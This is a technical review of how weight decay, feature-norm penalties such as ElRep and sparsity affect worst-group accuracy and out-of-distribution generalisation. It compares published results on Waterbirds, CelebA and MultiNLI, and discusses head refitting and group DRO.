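| Squared ℓ2 | 0.10 | 3.6 ± 0.8 | 13.6 ± 4.3 |
| ℓ1 | 0.22 | 3.3 ± 0.7 | 12.8 ± 4.6 |
| Both | 0.17 | 3.2 ± 0.7 | 11.8 ± 3.8 |

With 500 coefficients and 360 examples, ERM fits the training data almost exactly and does badly on new examples from the same domains. The penalties reduce that error by a factor of eight or nine, but they reduce the error in the unseen domain by a factor of only about five. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from reducing ordinary overfitting. Proposition 3, by contrast, describes a failure that remains with unlimited data.

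The differences among the three penalties are too small to rank them. The combined penalty left more spurious coefficients in use than ℓ1 alone, an average of about 132 compared with 97. It also left more core coefficients in use, 65 compared with 51, so spurious features outnumber core ones by about two to one under either penalty.

### Sparse classifiers in new distributions

In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) prove a theorem that explains more generally why using few features helps. They call a classifier k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the n available features. If the true rule is k-sparse, then with enough training examples, every k-sparse classifier that fits them all has an error of at most ε on a new distribution, as long as the features that the classifier or the true rule uses keep the same joint distribution. The other features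 may change in any way.

The number of examples needed grows with (V + k log n)/ε, apart from a logarithmic factor. V is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the classifiers are once the k features are chosen. The k log n term comes from having to find the right k features among all n, and it is small. For 10 features out of 2,048, it is about 76.

The condition must include the features the learned classifier uses. Aaronson and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the label equals the first of two binary features and the second is always 0 in training. A classifier that flips its answer whenever the second feature is 1 fits the training data perfectly. If the second feature is always 1 in the new domain, the classifier is always wrong, even though the first feature has the same distribution as in training.

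This explains the contrast in Shi and colleagues' theorem. The rank-limited classifier uses only core features, whose joint distribution stays the same in the new domain. The ℓ2 classifier also uses the spurious features, whose relation to the core features reverses, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

However, sparsity alone does not select the core features. If every waterbird in the training set were on water and every landbird on land, a classifier that used only the background would be as sparse as possible and would fit every example, but it would have no guarantee of generalising to a domain where backgrounds no longer match the birds. Sparsity reduces the number of features that must remain stable, but the data still have to rule out the unstable ones.

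Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version for classifiers that depend on a few directions in the input space instead of a few individual features. This restriction is closer to a low-rank representation, but for two classes it excludes very little. Any linear classifier depends on a single direction, the one along its weight vector, and that direction can mix the bird with the background. The guarantee then applies only if the joint distribution along that mixed direction and the directions of the true rule stays the same. For linear classifiers, the number of examples needed also grows with n instead of log n, so restricting the classifier to one direction does not reduce it.

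Neither version analyses a penalty or a training algorithm. Aaronson and colleagues list explicit algorithms and the role of the maximum margin as open problems.

They did, however, run an experiment with an ℓ1 penalty. They trained logistic regression on 2024 census data from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested it on data from Texas. The data had 711 columns, and the penalty's strength controlled how many the classifier used. Accuracy on the Californian training and validation data kept rising as the classifier used more columns. Balanced accuracy in Texas, the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, rose from 81.7% with 8 columns to a peak of 86.8% with about 102, then declined. Near this peak, the classifier also began to use columns whose distributions differed more between the two states.

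Aaronson and colleagues describe this as an association between sparsity and accuracy in the new domain. The experiment has no ℓ2 classifier for comparison. It is still a useful counterexample to the idea that such gains need a penalty on features, because the ℓ1 penalty acts on the weights of a linear classifier with fixed inputs.

### Results that vary only strength or place

Bombari and Mondelli vary only the strength of an ℓ2 penalty, not its form or where it is applied. They also show how reliance on the background limits performance in a new domain where objects and backgrounds are independent. If the model's outputs and the true values have mean zero and mean square 1, the squared error there is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), where C is the covariance they use to measure reliance. For C = 0.6, the error is at least 0.4. A penalty that increases reliance therefore raises this lower bound.

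*Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh, 2026) gives a result in which only the place of the penalty differs: on a linear layer's output or on its weights. For a layer h = Wx, the average of ‖h‖² is Tr(WΣₓWᵀ), where Σₓ is the matrix of average pairwise products of the inputs, while weight decay penalises ‖W‖²_F. Both penalties are sums of squares, but the penalty on h weighs most heavily on input directions with large variance, which is consistent with the earlier derivation for single cues.

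*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) derives the effect of weight decay during training on a linear layer that computes features from a frozen network's outputs. Decay on that layer's weights shrinks every feature vector at the same rate, regardless of the data. A penalty on the average squared feature norm would instead shrink the contribution of each input direction at a rate proportional to the data's variance in that direction.

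Tiwari and colleagues tested their penalty on modular arithmetic, where a network can fit the training examples long before it answers new ones correctly. With strong weight decay, the network generalised after about 15,500 epochs, with a spread of 1,500 over five seeds. With a plain penalty on the squared activations, it took about 15,000, with a spread of 2,000. Moving the squared penalty from the weights to the activations therefore made no clear difference to how soon the network generalised.

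Their own penalty pulls the activation norm towards a target value instead of zero, and it needed only 2,460 epochs. They attribute the gain to the stronger pull on directions with large variance, but the plain activation penalty also pulls harder on those directions. The target, which changes the penalty's shape, is a more likely explanation. The faster networks also had a higher effective rank, 443 compared with about 400 for the other two methods, so low rank does not explain the gain. The test examples came from the same arithmetic problem as the training examples, so these results do not show whether the penalty helps in a new domain.

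In a network with several trainable layers, the form of a penalty is also hard to separate from where it is applied. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) finds that stronger decay on the weight matrices reduces their rank more, until too much decay collapses their norms. Although the penalty is a sum of squares on each matrix, it acts much like a rank penalty, as the earlier identity for products of matrices would suggest.

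Analyses that assume fixed features also leave out how a network learns core and spurious features in the first place. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a network that learns its features, and argues that many robustness methods rely on tenuous assumptions about how this happens. One is that the network learns both kinds of feature and the last layer merely weights them badly. Wen and colleagues build ElRep on the same assumption.

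A proof that penalising the features generalises better than penalising the classification layer would have to compare the same form of penalty on each, in a model that trains both and is tested in a new domain. It would also have to limit the scale of whichever part is not penalised, to rule out the rescaling described earlier.

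## Which penalty gave better worst-group accuracy when the two were compared directly?

ElRep, which penalizes two norms of the learned features, gave better worst-group accuracy than weight decay on the classification layer in the one direct comparison, but the evidence is weak. Wen and colleagues added each penalty to ordinary training (ERM). ElRep's worst-group accuracy was 0.9 points higher on Waterbirds and 7.8 points higher on CelebA. The Waterbirds difference could easily be chance, and the CelebA difference comes from three training runs per method.

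### How the comparison worked

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on each dataset, reusing the training code and settings of earlier papers and adding only the penalty. They trained each version with three random seeds and tested each network at the checkpoint where its worst-group validation accuracy was highest. They chose ElRep's two penalty strengths by cross-validation.

Neither penalty uses group labels, but the stopping rule does, and using group labels this way can greatly affect worst-group accuracy. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that selecting ERM networks by average instead of worst-group validation accuracy lowered worst-group test accuracy by 15.6 points, averaged over four datasets. ElRep's results therefore don't show what worst-group accuracy it would reach without any group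 labels.

The table gives the comparison in percentages, along with the results for each feature norm on its own.

| Penalty added to ERM | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay on the head | 78.9 ± 0.6 | 89.7 ± 0.6 | 44.8 ± 3.4 | 95.8 ± 0.1 |
| Frobenius norm of the features | 78.0 ± 0.3 | 89.0 ± 0.2 | 43.9 ± 4.0 | 95.5 ± 0.1 |
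| Nuclear norm of the features | 78.8 ± 0.3 | 89.6 ± 0.5 | 44.1 ± 4.7 | 95.5 ± 0.1 |
| Both norms (ElRep) | 79.8 ± 0.4 | 89.5 ± 0.4 | 52.6 ± 0.8 | 95.5 ± 0.1 |

Neither norm alone beat the head penalty on either dataset. The first two rows give the closest comparison between penalizing the features and penalizing the head, because both use ℓ2-type penalties. The head penalty was ahead by 0.9 points on both datasets in that comparison, but those gaps are also too small to mean much.

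Wen and colleagues left CivilComments out of this comparison. They explain that BERT, the language model they used for it, follows its own learning schedule and can perform worse with a larger weight decay. The comparison therefore covers only image classifiers.

The paper does not report the strength of the head's weight decay or how it was chosen. If it was very weak, the head-penalty runs were close to plain ERM, and a better setting might have closed the gap. ElRep was tuned, so the experiment may have compared a tuned method with an untuned one.

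### What plain ERM would have scored

Wen and colleagues took their results for plain ERM from earlier papers. The worst-group accuracies they quote, 70.0% on Waterbirds and 45.0% on CelebA, match those in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023). On Waterbirds, ElRep gained 9.8 points over plain ERM and the head penalty gained 8.9.

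Four quite different penalties all scored between 78.0% and 79.8% on Waterbirds. Almost any penalty may help on this dataset, or plain ERM may also have scored about 78% in Wen and colleagues' set-up, in which case the penalties did very little. The similarity of the scores makes the second explanation plausible. Running plain ERM in the same code would show which is right.

Published ERM results vary enough that either interpretation is possible. The table below adds figures from *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) and *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which quotes an earlier benchmark.

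| Source of the ERM result | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues (2019), default settings | 60.0 | 41.1 |
| *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* | 64.9 | not listed |
| Park, Kim and colleagues | 69.1 | 62.6 |
| Deng and colleagues | 70.0 | 45.0 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 79.7 |

Idrissi and colleagues got the highest scores by tuning ERM as thoroughly as the more elaborate methods. For each dataset they tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, whole-network weight decay and batch size, ran each five times, and picked the best combination and stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy. Their ERM networks, which had the same architecture as ElRep's but no feature penalty, beat ElRep by 5.7 points on Waterbirds and 27.1 points on CelebA. Tuning thus made a much larger difference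 than the choice of penalty did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

### Did the penalties cost average accuracy?

The quoted Waterbirds averages, 97.1% for ERM and 89.5% for ElRep, probably weight the groups differently, so the 7.6-point gap may not be a real loss in accuracy. Published Waterbirds averages usually weight each group by its share of the training set, whereas a plain average over the more balanced test images gives the mismatched groups far more weight.

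For example, suppose a classifier is right on 99% of landbirds on land, 84% of landbirds on water, 70% of waterbirds on land and 94% of waterbirds on water. Its average accuracy is 97.0% when the groups are weighted by their proportions in the training set. If landbirds still make up 77% of the images but half of each kind of bird is on each background, the average is 89.3%, so the same classifier produces both of the averages that seem to conflict.

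Three observations support this explanation:

- The head penalty and each single norm also gave averages between 89.0% and 89.7%, and it would be odd for such different penalties to cost the same 7 to 8 points.
- Other papers report low averages for plain ERM too. The ERM networks with worst-group accuracies of 64.9% and 69.1% in the table above had averages of 90.7% and 84.1%.
- On CelebA, whose test set nobody rebalanced, the quoted ERM average of 94.8% is close to the penalised ones.

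The average accuracies that Wen and colleagues measured themselves are more reliable. ElRep's was 0.2 points below the head penalty's on Waterbirds and 0.3 points below on CelebA, so the two penalties reduce average accuracy by about the same amount.

### Is the CelebA gap larger than chance?

The answer depends on whether the "±" figures are standard deviations or standard errors. Wen and colleagues describe the spreads in their main results as standard deviations over three seeds. The tables that compare penalties repeat ElRep's results with the same means but smaller spreads. On CelebA, for instance, 52.6 ± 1.4 becomes 52.6 ± 0.8. The spreads of the other repeated results are also smaller by a factor of √3, apart from rounding. Dividing a standard deviation by the square root of the number of runs gives the standard error of the mean, so the spreads in the comparison tables are almost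 certainly standard errors.

On that reading, the CelebA gap of 7.8 points has a standard error of √(3.4² + 0.8²), or about 3.5 points, so the gap is 2.2 standard errors wide. A t-test that allows for unequal spreads gives a p-value of about 0.14, which misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The same gap in standard errors would just pass with many runs, but each method had only three, so the standard errors are themselves rough estimates. The Waterbirds gap is only about 1.2 standard errors wide.

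The gaps also amount to few test images. If the worst groups are the usual ones, the 7.8-point gap is about 14 of the 180 images of blond men in the CelebA test set, and the 0.9-point gap is about six of the 642 images of waterbirds on land.

The other CelebA runs make the gap somewhat more credible. The head penalty and the two single norms all averaged about 44%, close to the quoted ERM figure. As one group, these nine runs have a mean of 44.3% with a standard error of about 2.3 points, which puts ElRep more than three standard errors ahead. But this calculation assumes the three penalties are interchangeable, and nobody would have grouped them before seeing the results.

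It is also hard to explain why two norms that do nothing separately should add more than 8 points together. Wen and colleagues tested the same norms in 13 other combinations of dataset and training method. ElRep never beat the better single norm by more than 1.2 points in these, and once it did worse. If the norms interacted strongly, the effect should probably have appeared more than once. ElRep may have benefited from having two strengths to tune, since its search could cover more settings than a search over one norm.

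Wen and colleagues also point out that ElRep's results usually vary less between seeds. On CelebA, its standard deviation was 1.4 points, compared with about 5.9 for the head penalty. If the effect is real, a single training run with ElRep would be more reliable. But three runs give a poor estimate of spread, and a standard test for a difference between these two standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.1.

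### ElRep on top of other training methods

Wen and colleagues also added ElRep to four methods that use group labels. Upweighting gives examples from small groups more weight in the loss. Subsampling trains on a small subset with balanced groups. PDE, from Deng and colleagues, starts with such a subset and gradually adds the remaining data. Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group. The table shows worst-group accuracy with and without ElRep.

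| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.0 → 79.8 | 45.0 → 52.6 | 58.2 → 60.5 |
| Upweighting | 88.0 → 89.1 | 83.3 → 90.2 | not tested |
| Subsampling | 86.9 → 88.7 | 86.1 → 89.6 | 64.7 → 70.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.7 → 88.8 | 86.3 → 91.4 | 69.4 → 70.5 |
| PDE | 90.3 → 90.4 | 91.0 → 91.4 | 71.5 → 71.7 |

All 14 changes are improvements. The gains with PDE are at most 0.4 points, while those for upweighting and group DRO on CelebA are well beyond the variation between seeds. But as with ERM, the figures without ElRep come from earlier papers, and variation between seeds doesn't include differences between set-ups, which can be large. When Deng and colleagues trained group DRO on Waterbirds with a higher learning rate and less weight decay, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.3%.

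Either norm alone produced most of these gains. On CelebA, upweighting reached 89.4% with the Frobenius norm, 89.7% with the nuclear norm and 90.2% with both. Wen and colleagues tested the head penalty only with ERM, so it is unclear whether it would have done as well with upweighting.

A strong enough head penalty made reweighting effective in Sagawa and colleagues' random-feature experiments. A feature penalty could help upweighting in the same way, without doing anything specific to spurious features.

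The group DRO results are better evidence that ElRep has a distinct benefit. Deng and colleagues trained group DRO with a whole-network weight decay of 1 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, which is 10,000 and 1,000 times the usual setting for a ResNet-50. If Wen and colleagues kept those values, as their description suggests, ElRep gained 2.1 points on Waterbirds and 5.1 on CelebA over a baseline that already applied an ℓ2 penalty to the classification layer.

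Some of the Waterbirds gains are unlikely to come from ignoring the background. In the study of superclass guidance, ERM trained and tested on images with the backgrounds removed had a worst-group accuracy of 85.6%, so the background could not have caused the remaining errors. Upweighting, subsampling, group DRO and PDE all exceeded this accuracy before Wen and colleagues added ElRep. Accuracy without backgrounds could be higher with other training settings, but an improvement from 88.0% to 89.1% may reflect better recognition of birds or a different balance between the classes.

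ElRep lowered average accuracy most clearly on CivilComments. Adding it to group DRO reduced the average from 89.6% to 79.0% and raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points, while adding it to PDE reduced the average from 86.3% to 80.7% and raised worst-group accuracy by 0.2 points. The reported averages on CelebA look better, but group DRO's apparent rise from 90.5% to 92.8% may not be real. Deng and colleagues give its average without ElRep as 92.9%, with the same worst-group accuracy that Wen and colleagues quote.

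### A shift between the classes

As Wen and colleagues increased λ₁ or λ₂ on CelebA, accuracy rose for blond men and blond women and fell for both non-blond groups. With strong enough penalties, accuracy on the blond groups exceeded the average.

Wen and colleagues' results look more like a shift toward predicting "blond" for everyone than a reduced reliance on gender. In CelebA, being a man counts as evidence against blond hair, so a classifier that gave gender less weight would call more men and fewer women blond. Accuracy would then rise for blond men and fall for blond women.

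A small model shows how similar the two changes look in worst-group accuracy. Suppose the score is the sum of four parts, and a positive total means "blond":

- a hair signal of +1.4 for blond people and −1.4 for others
- a gender signal of +0.6 for women and −0.6 for men
- a constant of −0.9, because blond hair is rare in the training data
- random noise with a standard deviation of 1

The averages below use the group sizes in CelebA's training set.

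| Change to the classifier | Blond men | Blond women | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 86.4% | 95.5% | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Constant raised to −0.7 | 54.0% | 90.3% | 93.3% | 99.7% | 95.2% |
| Gender signal reduced to ±0.4 | 54.0% | 81.6% | 97.1% | 99.7% | 95.6% |

A shift towards predicting "blond" and a reduction in reliance on gender each raise worst-group accuracy by 8 points, about the size of ElRep's lead. The curves match the shift towards "blond", since accuracy rises in both blond groups and falls in both non-blond groups. A penalty could still cause both changes, with the shift hiding a smaller reduction in reliance on gender.

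A second experiment points the same way. Wen and colleagues cut the two non-blond groups to about 1%, making non-blond the rare class. The trends reversed, with stronger penalties helping both non-blond groups and hurting both blond ones. Most blond people in the reduced data were still women, so the gender cue still worked against blond men. If the penalty mainly weakened that cue, blond men should have gained again. Instead, the penalty helped whichever class was rare.

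Wen and colleagues present this as useful when only the accuracy of small groups matters, since a user can raise the penalties until they start to overwhelm the classification loss. They do not explain why the rare class benefits. The penalties do not use class labels, so the benefit must come from their interaction with the classification loss, or perhaps with the stopping rule, which picks the point in training when worst-group accuracy is highest.

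Idrissi and colleagues tested two simpler ways to shift a classifier towards the rare class. Both need class labels but no group labels during training. One samples the classes equally often, and the other discards examples until the classes are the same size.

| Training method | CelebA, worst group | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 85.5 ± 1.0 |
| Equal sampling of classes | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 86.1 ± 0.7 |
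| Discarding to equal class sizes | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 82.4 ± 1.7 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 87.6 ± 1.6 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 3.4 |

On CelebA, sampling the classes equally closed a little under half of the gap between ERM and group DRO, and scored 30 points above ERM with ElRep. Idrissi and colleagues' ERM already scored 79.7% without it, so most of those 30 points come from tuning. Class sampling added 3.2 points, which is less than two standard errors. Discarding examples didn't help, possibly because it can remove much of a small group by accident. These results show that class balance can affect worst-group accuracy, but not that it explains ElRep's gain.

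ElRep appeared to add 3.5 to 6.9 points to upweighting, subsampling and group DRO on CelebA, even though these group-balanced methods already give the two classes similar weight. This suggests that class balance doesn't fully explain ElRep's gains and that the feature penalties have some further effect, unless the copied baselines are too low.

A fairer test would adjust each classifier's threshold until it was equally accurate on both classes before comparing the worst groups. In the small model, this means setting the constant to zero. Worst-group accuracy is then 78.8% for both the original classifier and the one with the raised constant, but 84.1% for the one that uses gender less. This test would require no further training of Wen and colleagues' networks. Retraining the head on balanced data is a related check that also shows whether the features have changed.

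### Later tests of ElRep

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have independently rerun the comparison between ElRep and a head penalty. Park, Kim and colleagues did test ElRep against their own method. They copied Wen and colleagues' results for group DRO with ElRep on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, and added new results on MetaShift (photographs of cats and dogs in different surroundings), a set of coloured digits, and MultiNLI.

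| Method | MetaShift | Coloured digits | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.6 ± 0.4 | 30.9 ± 2.7 | 66.8 ± 0.5 |
| Group DRO | 85.6 ± 0.4 | 73.1 ± 0.1 | 76.0 ± 0.7 |
| PDE | 78.1 ± 0.1 | 72.9 ± 0.3 | 65.8 ± 0.6 |
| ElRep | 72.1 ± 2.5 | 46.5 ± 4.3 | 66.8 ± 5.2 |

ElRep's worst-group accuracy was 10.5 points below ERM's on MetaShift, 15.6 points above it on the coloured digits and equal to it on MultiNLI. It was well below group DRO's on all three datasets. If the new runs combined ElRep with group DRO, as the copied ones did, adding the feature penalties lowered group DRO's accuracy by 9 to 27 points.

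These results may understate what ElRep can do. Its best penalty strengths could differ on new datasets, and researchers have less reason to tune a competing method than their own. PDE also fell below ERM on MetaShift and MultiNLI, after easily beating it on the datasets its designers used, which suggests that the set-up was unfavourable to methods developed elsewhere. Even so, the consistent gains in Wen and colleagues' experiments did not carry over when other researchers tested ElRep on new datasets.

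## When weight decay helps the worst group, has it changed the head or the features?

When weight decay raises worst-group accuracy, most of the change appears to be in the head. Izmailov and colleagues found that decay helped on CelebA, but the advantage disappeared once they refitted every network's head on balanced data. They applied decay to the whole network, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a penalty on the head. In several other experiments, stronger decay lowered worst-group accuracy under ordinary training.

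### How the test works

The test uses deep feature reweighting (DFR), the head-refitting method mentioned earlier. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced it as a way to repair trained classifiers. Izmailov and colleagues then used it to measure how well a linear head can recover the core feature from a network's features. The procedure has six steps:

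1. Train the network with whatever method or penalty is under study, then freeze it and discard its head.
2. Take held-out examples with known groups. Keep all of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each other group. The Waterbirds validation set gives 4 × 133 = 532 images.
3. Compute the features of these examples and standardise each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
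4. Fit a new head by logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty, whose strength comes from a search on validation data.
5. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.
6. Measure worst-group accuracy on the test set.

Suppose one network scores 80% in its worst group and another scores 60%, but both score 90% with new heads. The core feature was equally easy to recover from both networks, so the original gap came from the heads. If the gap had remained with the new heads, the features would have differed in quality.

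The standardisation in step 3 matters for comparing penalties because it stops a change in feature scale from distorting the refit as described earlier.

The examples used to refit the head also need to be new to the network. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the head on a balanced part of the training data, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 80.7%, compared with 88.3% when they used held-out data. The network had already fitted the training images, so their features no longer resembled those of new images from the same group.

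The test shows whether the change is in the head or the features, but not what caused it. A penalty on the head's weights can change the features during training, because the gradients that train the features pass through the head.

### Ordinary training and group DRO

Izmailov and colleagues first applied the test to ERM and group DRO. The table gives worst-group accuracy with the original and refitted heads. The satellite-image dataset FMOW covers 62 types of building or land use, and its groups are world regions.

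| Dataset | ERM | ERM, new head | Group DRO | Group DRO, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.8 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| CelebA | 44.0 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| CivilComments, coarse version | 61.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 77.3 |
| MultiNLI | 67.5 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| FMOW | 31.4 | 41.6 | 33.1 | 42.5 |

On CelebA, group DRO's lead over ERM shrank from 46.6 points to 1.7. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, ERM finished slightly ahead. The final scores were similar even though group DRO was tuned for worst-group accuracy and the ERM networks used default settings.

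The group DRO figures come from the checkpoint with the best worst-group validation accuracy. By the end of training, the model's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 68.5%, but replacing the head raised it to 88.2%. Most of the accuracy lost by training too long was therefore also due to the head.

Kirichenko and colleagues also checked the features by removing the backgrounds. An ERM network trained on ordinary Waterbirds images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% when the same birds appeared on plain grey. A network trained only on birds with grey backgrounds scored 95.5%. The first network had learned to recognise the birds almost as well, but the backgrounds often overrode that information.

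### What happened when weight decay varied

Izmailov and colleagues trained ERM networks with seven strengths of weight decay, from 0 to 0.01. On CelebA, zero decay gave the lowest worst-group accuracy with the original heads, about 5 points below the best setting, but the highest with refitted heads. On Waterbirds, zero decay also did worse than the best setting with the original heads and was close to the best with refitted heads. They conclude that decay can make the head rely less on spurious features without making the core features easier to recover.

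FMOW was the only dataset where some decay seemed to improve the features. However, its groups are defined by region alone, not by a combination of label and region, and its test images come from later years than its training images. Izmailov and colleagues do not try to make the classifier ignore region on FMOW. Decay may have helped the network generalise to new images without changing its reliance on a spurious feature.

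The decay applied to every layer, so it could have changed the head indirectly. Decay on normalised layers changes their effective learning rate, which could alter the features they learn, and different features would lead to a different head. To isolate the effect of the head penalty, an experiment would have to vary only the head's decay and then apply the same refit.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested higher weight decay with and without data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images. The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after the refit.

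| Dataset and augmentation | Decay | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, with | 0.001 | 74.9 | 92.9 |
| Waterbirds, with | 0.01 | 24.1 | 88.0 |
| Waterbirds, without | 0.001 | 73.4 | 90.9 |
| Waterbirds, without | 0.01 | 66.4 | 90.1 |
| CelebA, with | 0.0001 | 46.9 | 88.3 |
| CelebA, with | 0.001 | 44.3 | 86.2 |
| CelebA, without | 0.0001 | 46.7 | 86.9 |
| CelebA, without | 0.001 | 40.6 | 85.6 |

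In all four pairs, increasing weight decay tenfold lowered worst-group accuracy both before and after the refit. The losses ranged from 2.6 to 50.8 points with the original heads but only from 0.8 to 4.9 with new ones. So when decay hurts the worst group, most of the harm also seems to be in the head.

The individual figures are less certain. Three of the four Waterbirds settings have no reported spread, and the CelebA scores with more decay varied by 6 to 9 points between runs before the refit. The 24.1% looks especially uncertain, because the network that scored 73.8% in the grey-background experiment had the same decay, learning rate, batch size and augmentation. It differed in training for 50 epochs instead of 100 and in using a regenerated version of the dataset.

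These results don't directly contradict the benefit that Izmailov and colleagues saw on CelebA, because Kirichenko and colleagues did not test zero decay. A little decay could help while more does harm. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (2021) attributes the uncertainty about how well bias mitigation methods work to such differences between study protocols.

### Very strong decay can damage the features

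Izmailov and colleagues also varied weight decay when fine-tuning BERT on MultiNLI, where negation words are the spurious cue. They fitted two new heads on the same features, one to predict the label and one to detect negation. The last row is for a BERT model trained from random weights without weight decay.

| Weight decay | Worst group, original head | Worst group, new head | Worst group when detecting negation | Average accuracy, original head |
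|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.1 | 73.8 | 83.6 | 82.3 |
| 1 | 63.2 | 74.6 | 90.1 | 81.4 |
| 3 | 43.0 | 66.0 | 94.4 | 74.5 |
| 10 | 23.4 | 39.9 | 66.0 | 63.5 |
| 0, no pretraining | 26.0 | 45.4 | 94.9 | 59.1 |

At a decay of 1, the new head did only 0.8 points better than at zero. At 3, the features were clearly worse. The label was harder to recover, while negation was easier to detect than at any other decay in the table. Stronger decay removed information about the core feature before it removed the spurious one.

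Decay of this strength may erase what BERT learned in pretraining. In common versions of AdamW, the optimiser used here, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay. If the learning rate fell steadily from 0.00001 to zero over the roughly 64,000 steps of these runs, a decay of 1 would by itself shrink a weight by 28%, a decay of 3 by 62% and a decay of 10 by 96%. Training also rebuilds useful weights, but at a decay of 10 the scores for predicting the label are close to those of the model without pretraining.

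### Why group DRO needed a strong penalty

The best-known case for strong weight decay comes from 2019 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. They raised the ℓ2 penalty on all weights from the usual 0.0001 to 1 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the training and test sets.

| Method and penalty | Waterbirds, training | Waterbirds, test | CelebA, training | CelebA, test |
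|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, usual | 100.0 | 60.0 | 99.9 | 41.1 |
| ERM, strong | 35.7 | 21.3 | 40.4 | 37.8 |
| Group DRO, usual | 100.0 | 76.9 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| Group DRO, strong | 97.5 | 84.6 | 93.4 | 86.7 |

The strong penalty raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy by 7.7 points on Waterbirds and 45.6 on CelebA. Under ERM, which doesn't use group labels, it lowered worst-group accuracy by 38.7 points on Waterbirds and 3.3 on CelebA. ERM's average accuracy showed little sign of these losses, falling by only 1.6 points on Waterbirds and rising by 1.0 on CelebA.

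As with the reweighted random-feature models described earlier, group DRO has an effect only if the penalty is strong enough to prevent a perfect fit, so that the network gets some training examples wrong. Under ERM, errors in a small group barely affect the average loss, so accuracy on that group falls. Group DRO keeps the small group's training accuracy high, and the penalty brings its test accuracy closer to its training accuracy.

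The benefit did not extend to MultiNLI, where a stronger penalty on BERT gave group DRO similar or worse results. Early stopping worked better there, raising group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%. On the image datasets, early stopping had much the same effect as the strong penalty. ERM's worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7% on Waterbirds and 25.0% on CelebA, while group DRO's reached 86.0% and 88.3%.

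The refitting results suggest that group DRO's strong weight decay is not necessary for good features. Izmailov and colleagues tried weight decay of up to 1 when searching for the best group DRO settings on Waterbirds. ERM networks trained with a decay of 0.0001 still matched the selected group DRO networks after both received new heads.

### Why a new head helps

DFR changes the head's training data as well as its weights, and later work has tried to separate the two effects. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, found that refitting the head could help even without balanced groups. They trained the network on one part of the training data and refitted the head on the rest, balancing only the classes. Worst-group accuracy was up to 17 points higher than with class-balanced ERM on all the data.

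Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, attribute the gains from refitting the head to better group balance in the held-out data. They varied the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, separately for the network's training data and the held-out data used for refitting, while keeping the amount of data constant. Refitting gave significant gains only when the held-out data was better balanced than the training data. At a given balance, a refitted head scored about as well as a whole network trained at that balance, and the two scores had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

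Hill and colleagues argue that the "free lunch" had two sources. On CelebA and CivilComments, the class-balancing method had weakened the ERM baseline, which left more room for improvement. On Waterbirds, the refit used the validation data, which are more balanced than the training data.

Class balance also makes the weight-decay result on CelebA harder to interpret. In LaBonte and colleagues' experiments, a head refitted with balanced classes had a worst-group accuracy of 73.7%, compared with 87.0% when the groups were balanced as well. Plain ERM usually scores around 45%, so much of DFR's gain on this dataset may come from predicting "blond" more often. Decay could have helped in the same way, in which case its advantage would disappear after a balanced refit even if it had never reduced the head's reliance on gender.

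Hill and colleagues also tested two ideas from the theory of fixed and jointly trained features. Neural collapse, which they had expected to explain the biased original head, was incomplete on all four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual training. They had also expected the new head to approach the max-margin classifier, but it was still some way from it after ten times the usual number of steps. Results about max-margin heads therefore describe a limit that heads trained for a normal time may not reach.

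### What the test can miss

Waterbirds is a poor dataset for detecting changes in the features, because pretraining already supplies most of what the task needs. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained only a new head on balanced Waterbirds data. It reached 88.2% accuracy in the worst group. Fine-tuning the features on Waterbirds raised this to 92.9%, so even a penalty that stopped the network from learning new features could lower worst-group accuracy by less than 5 points.

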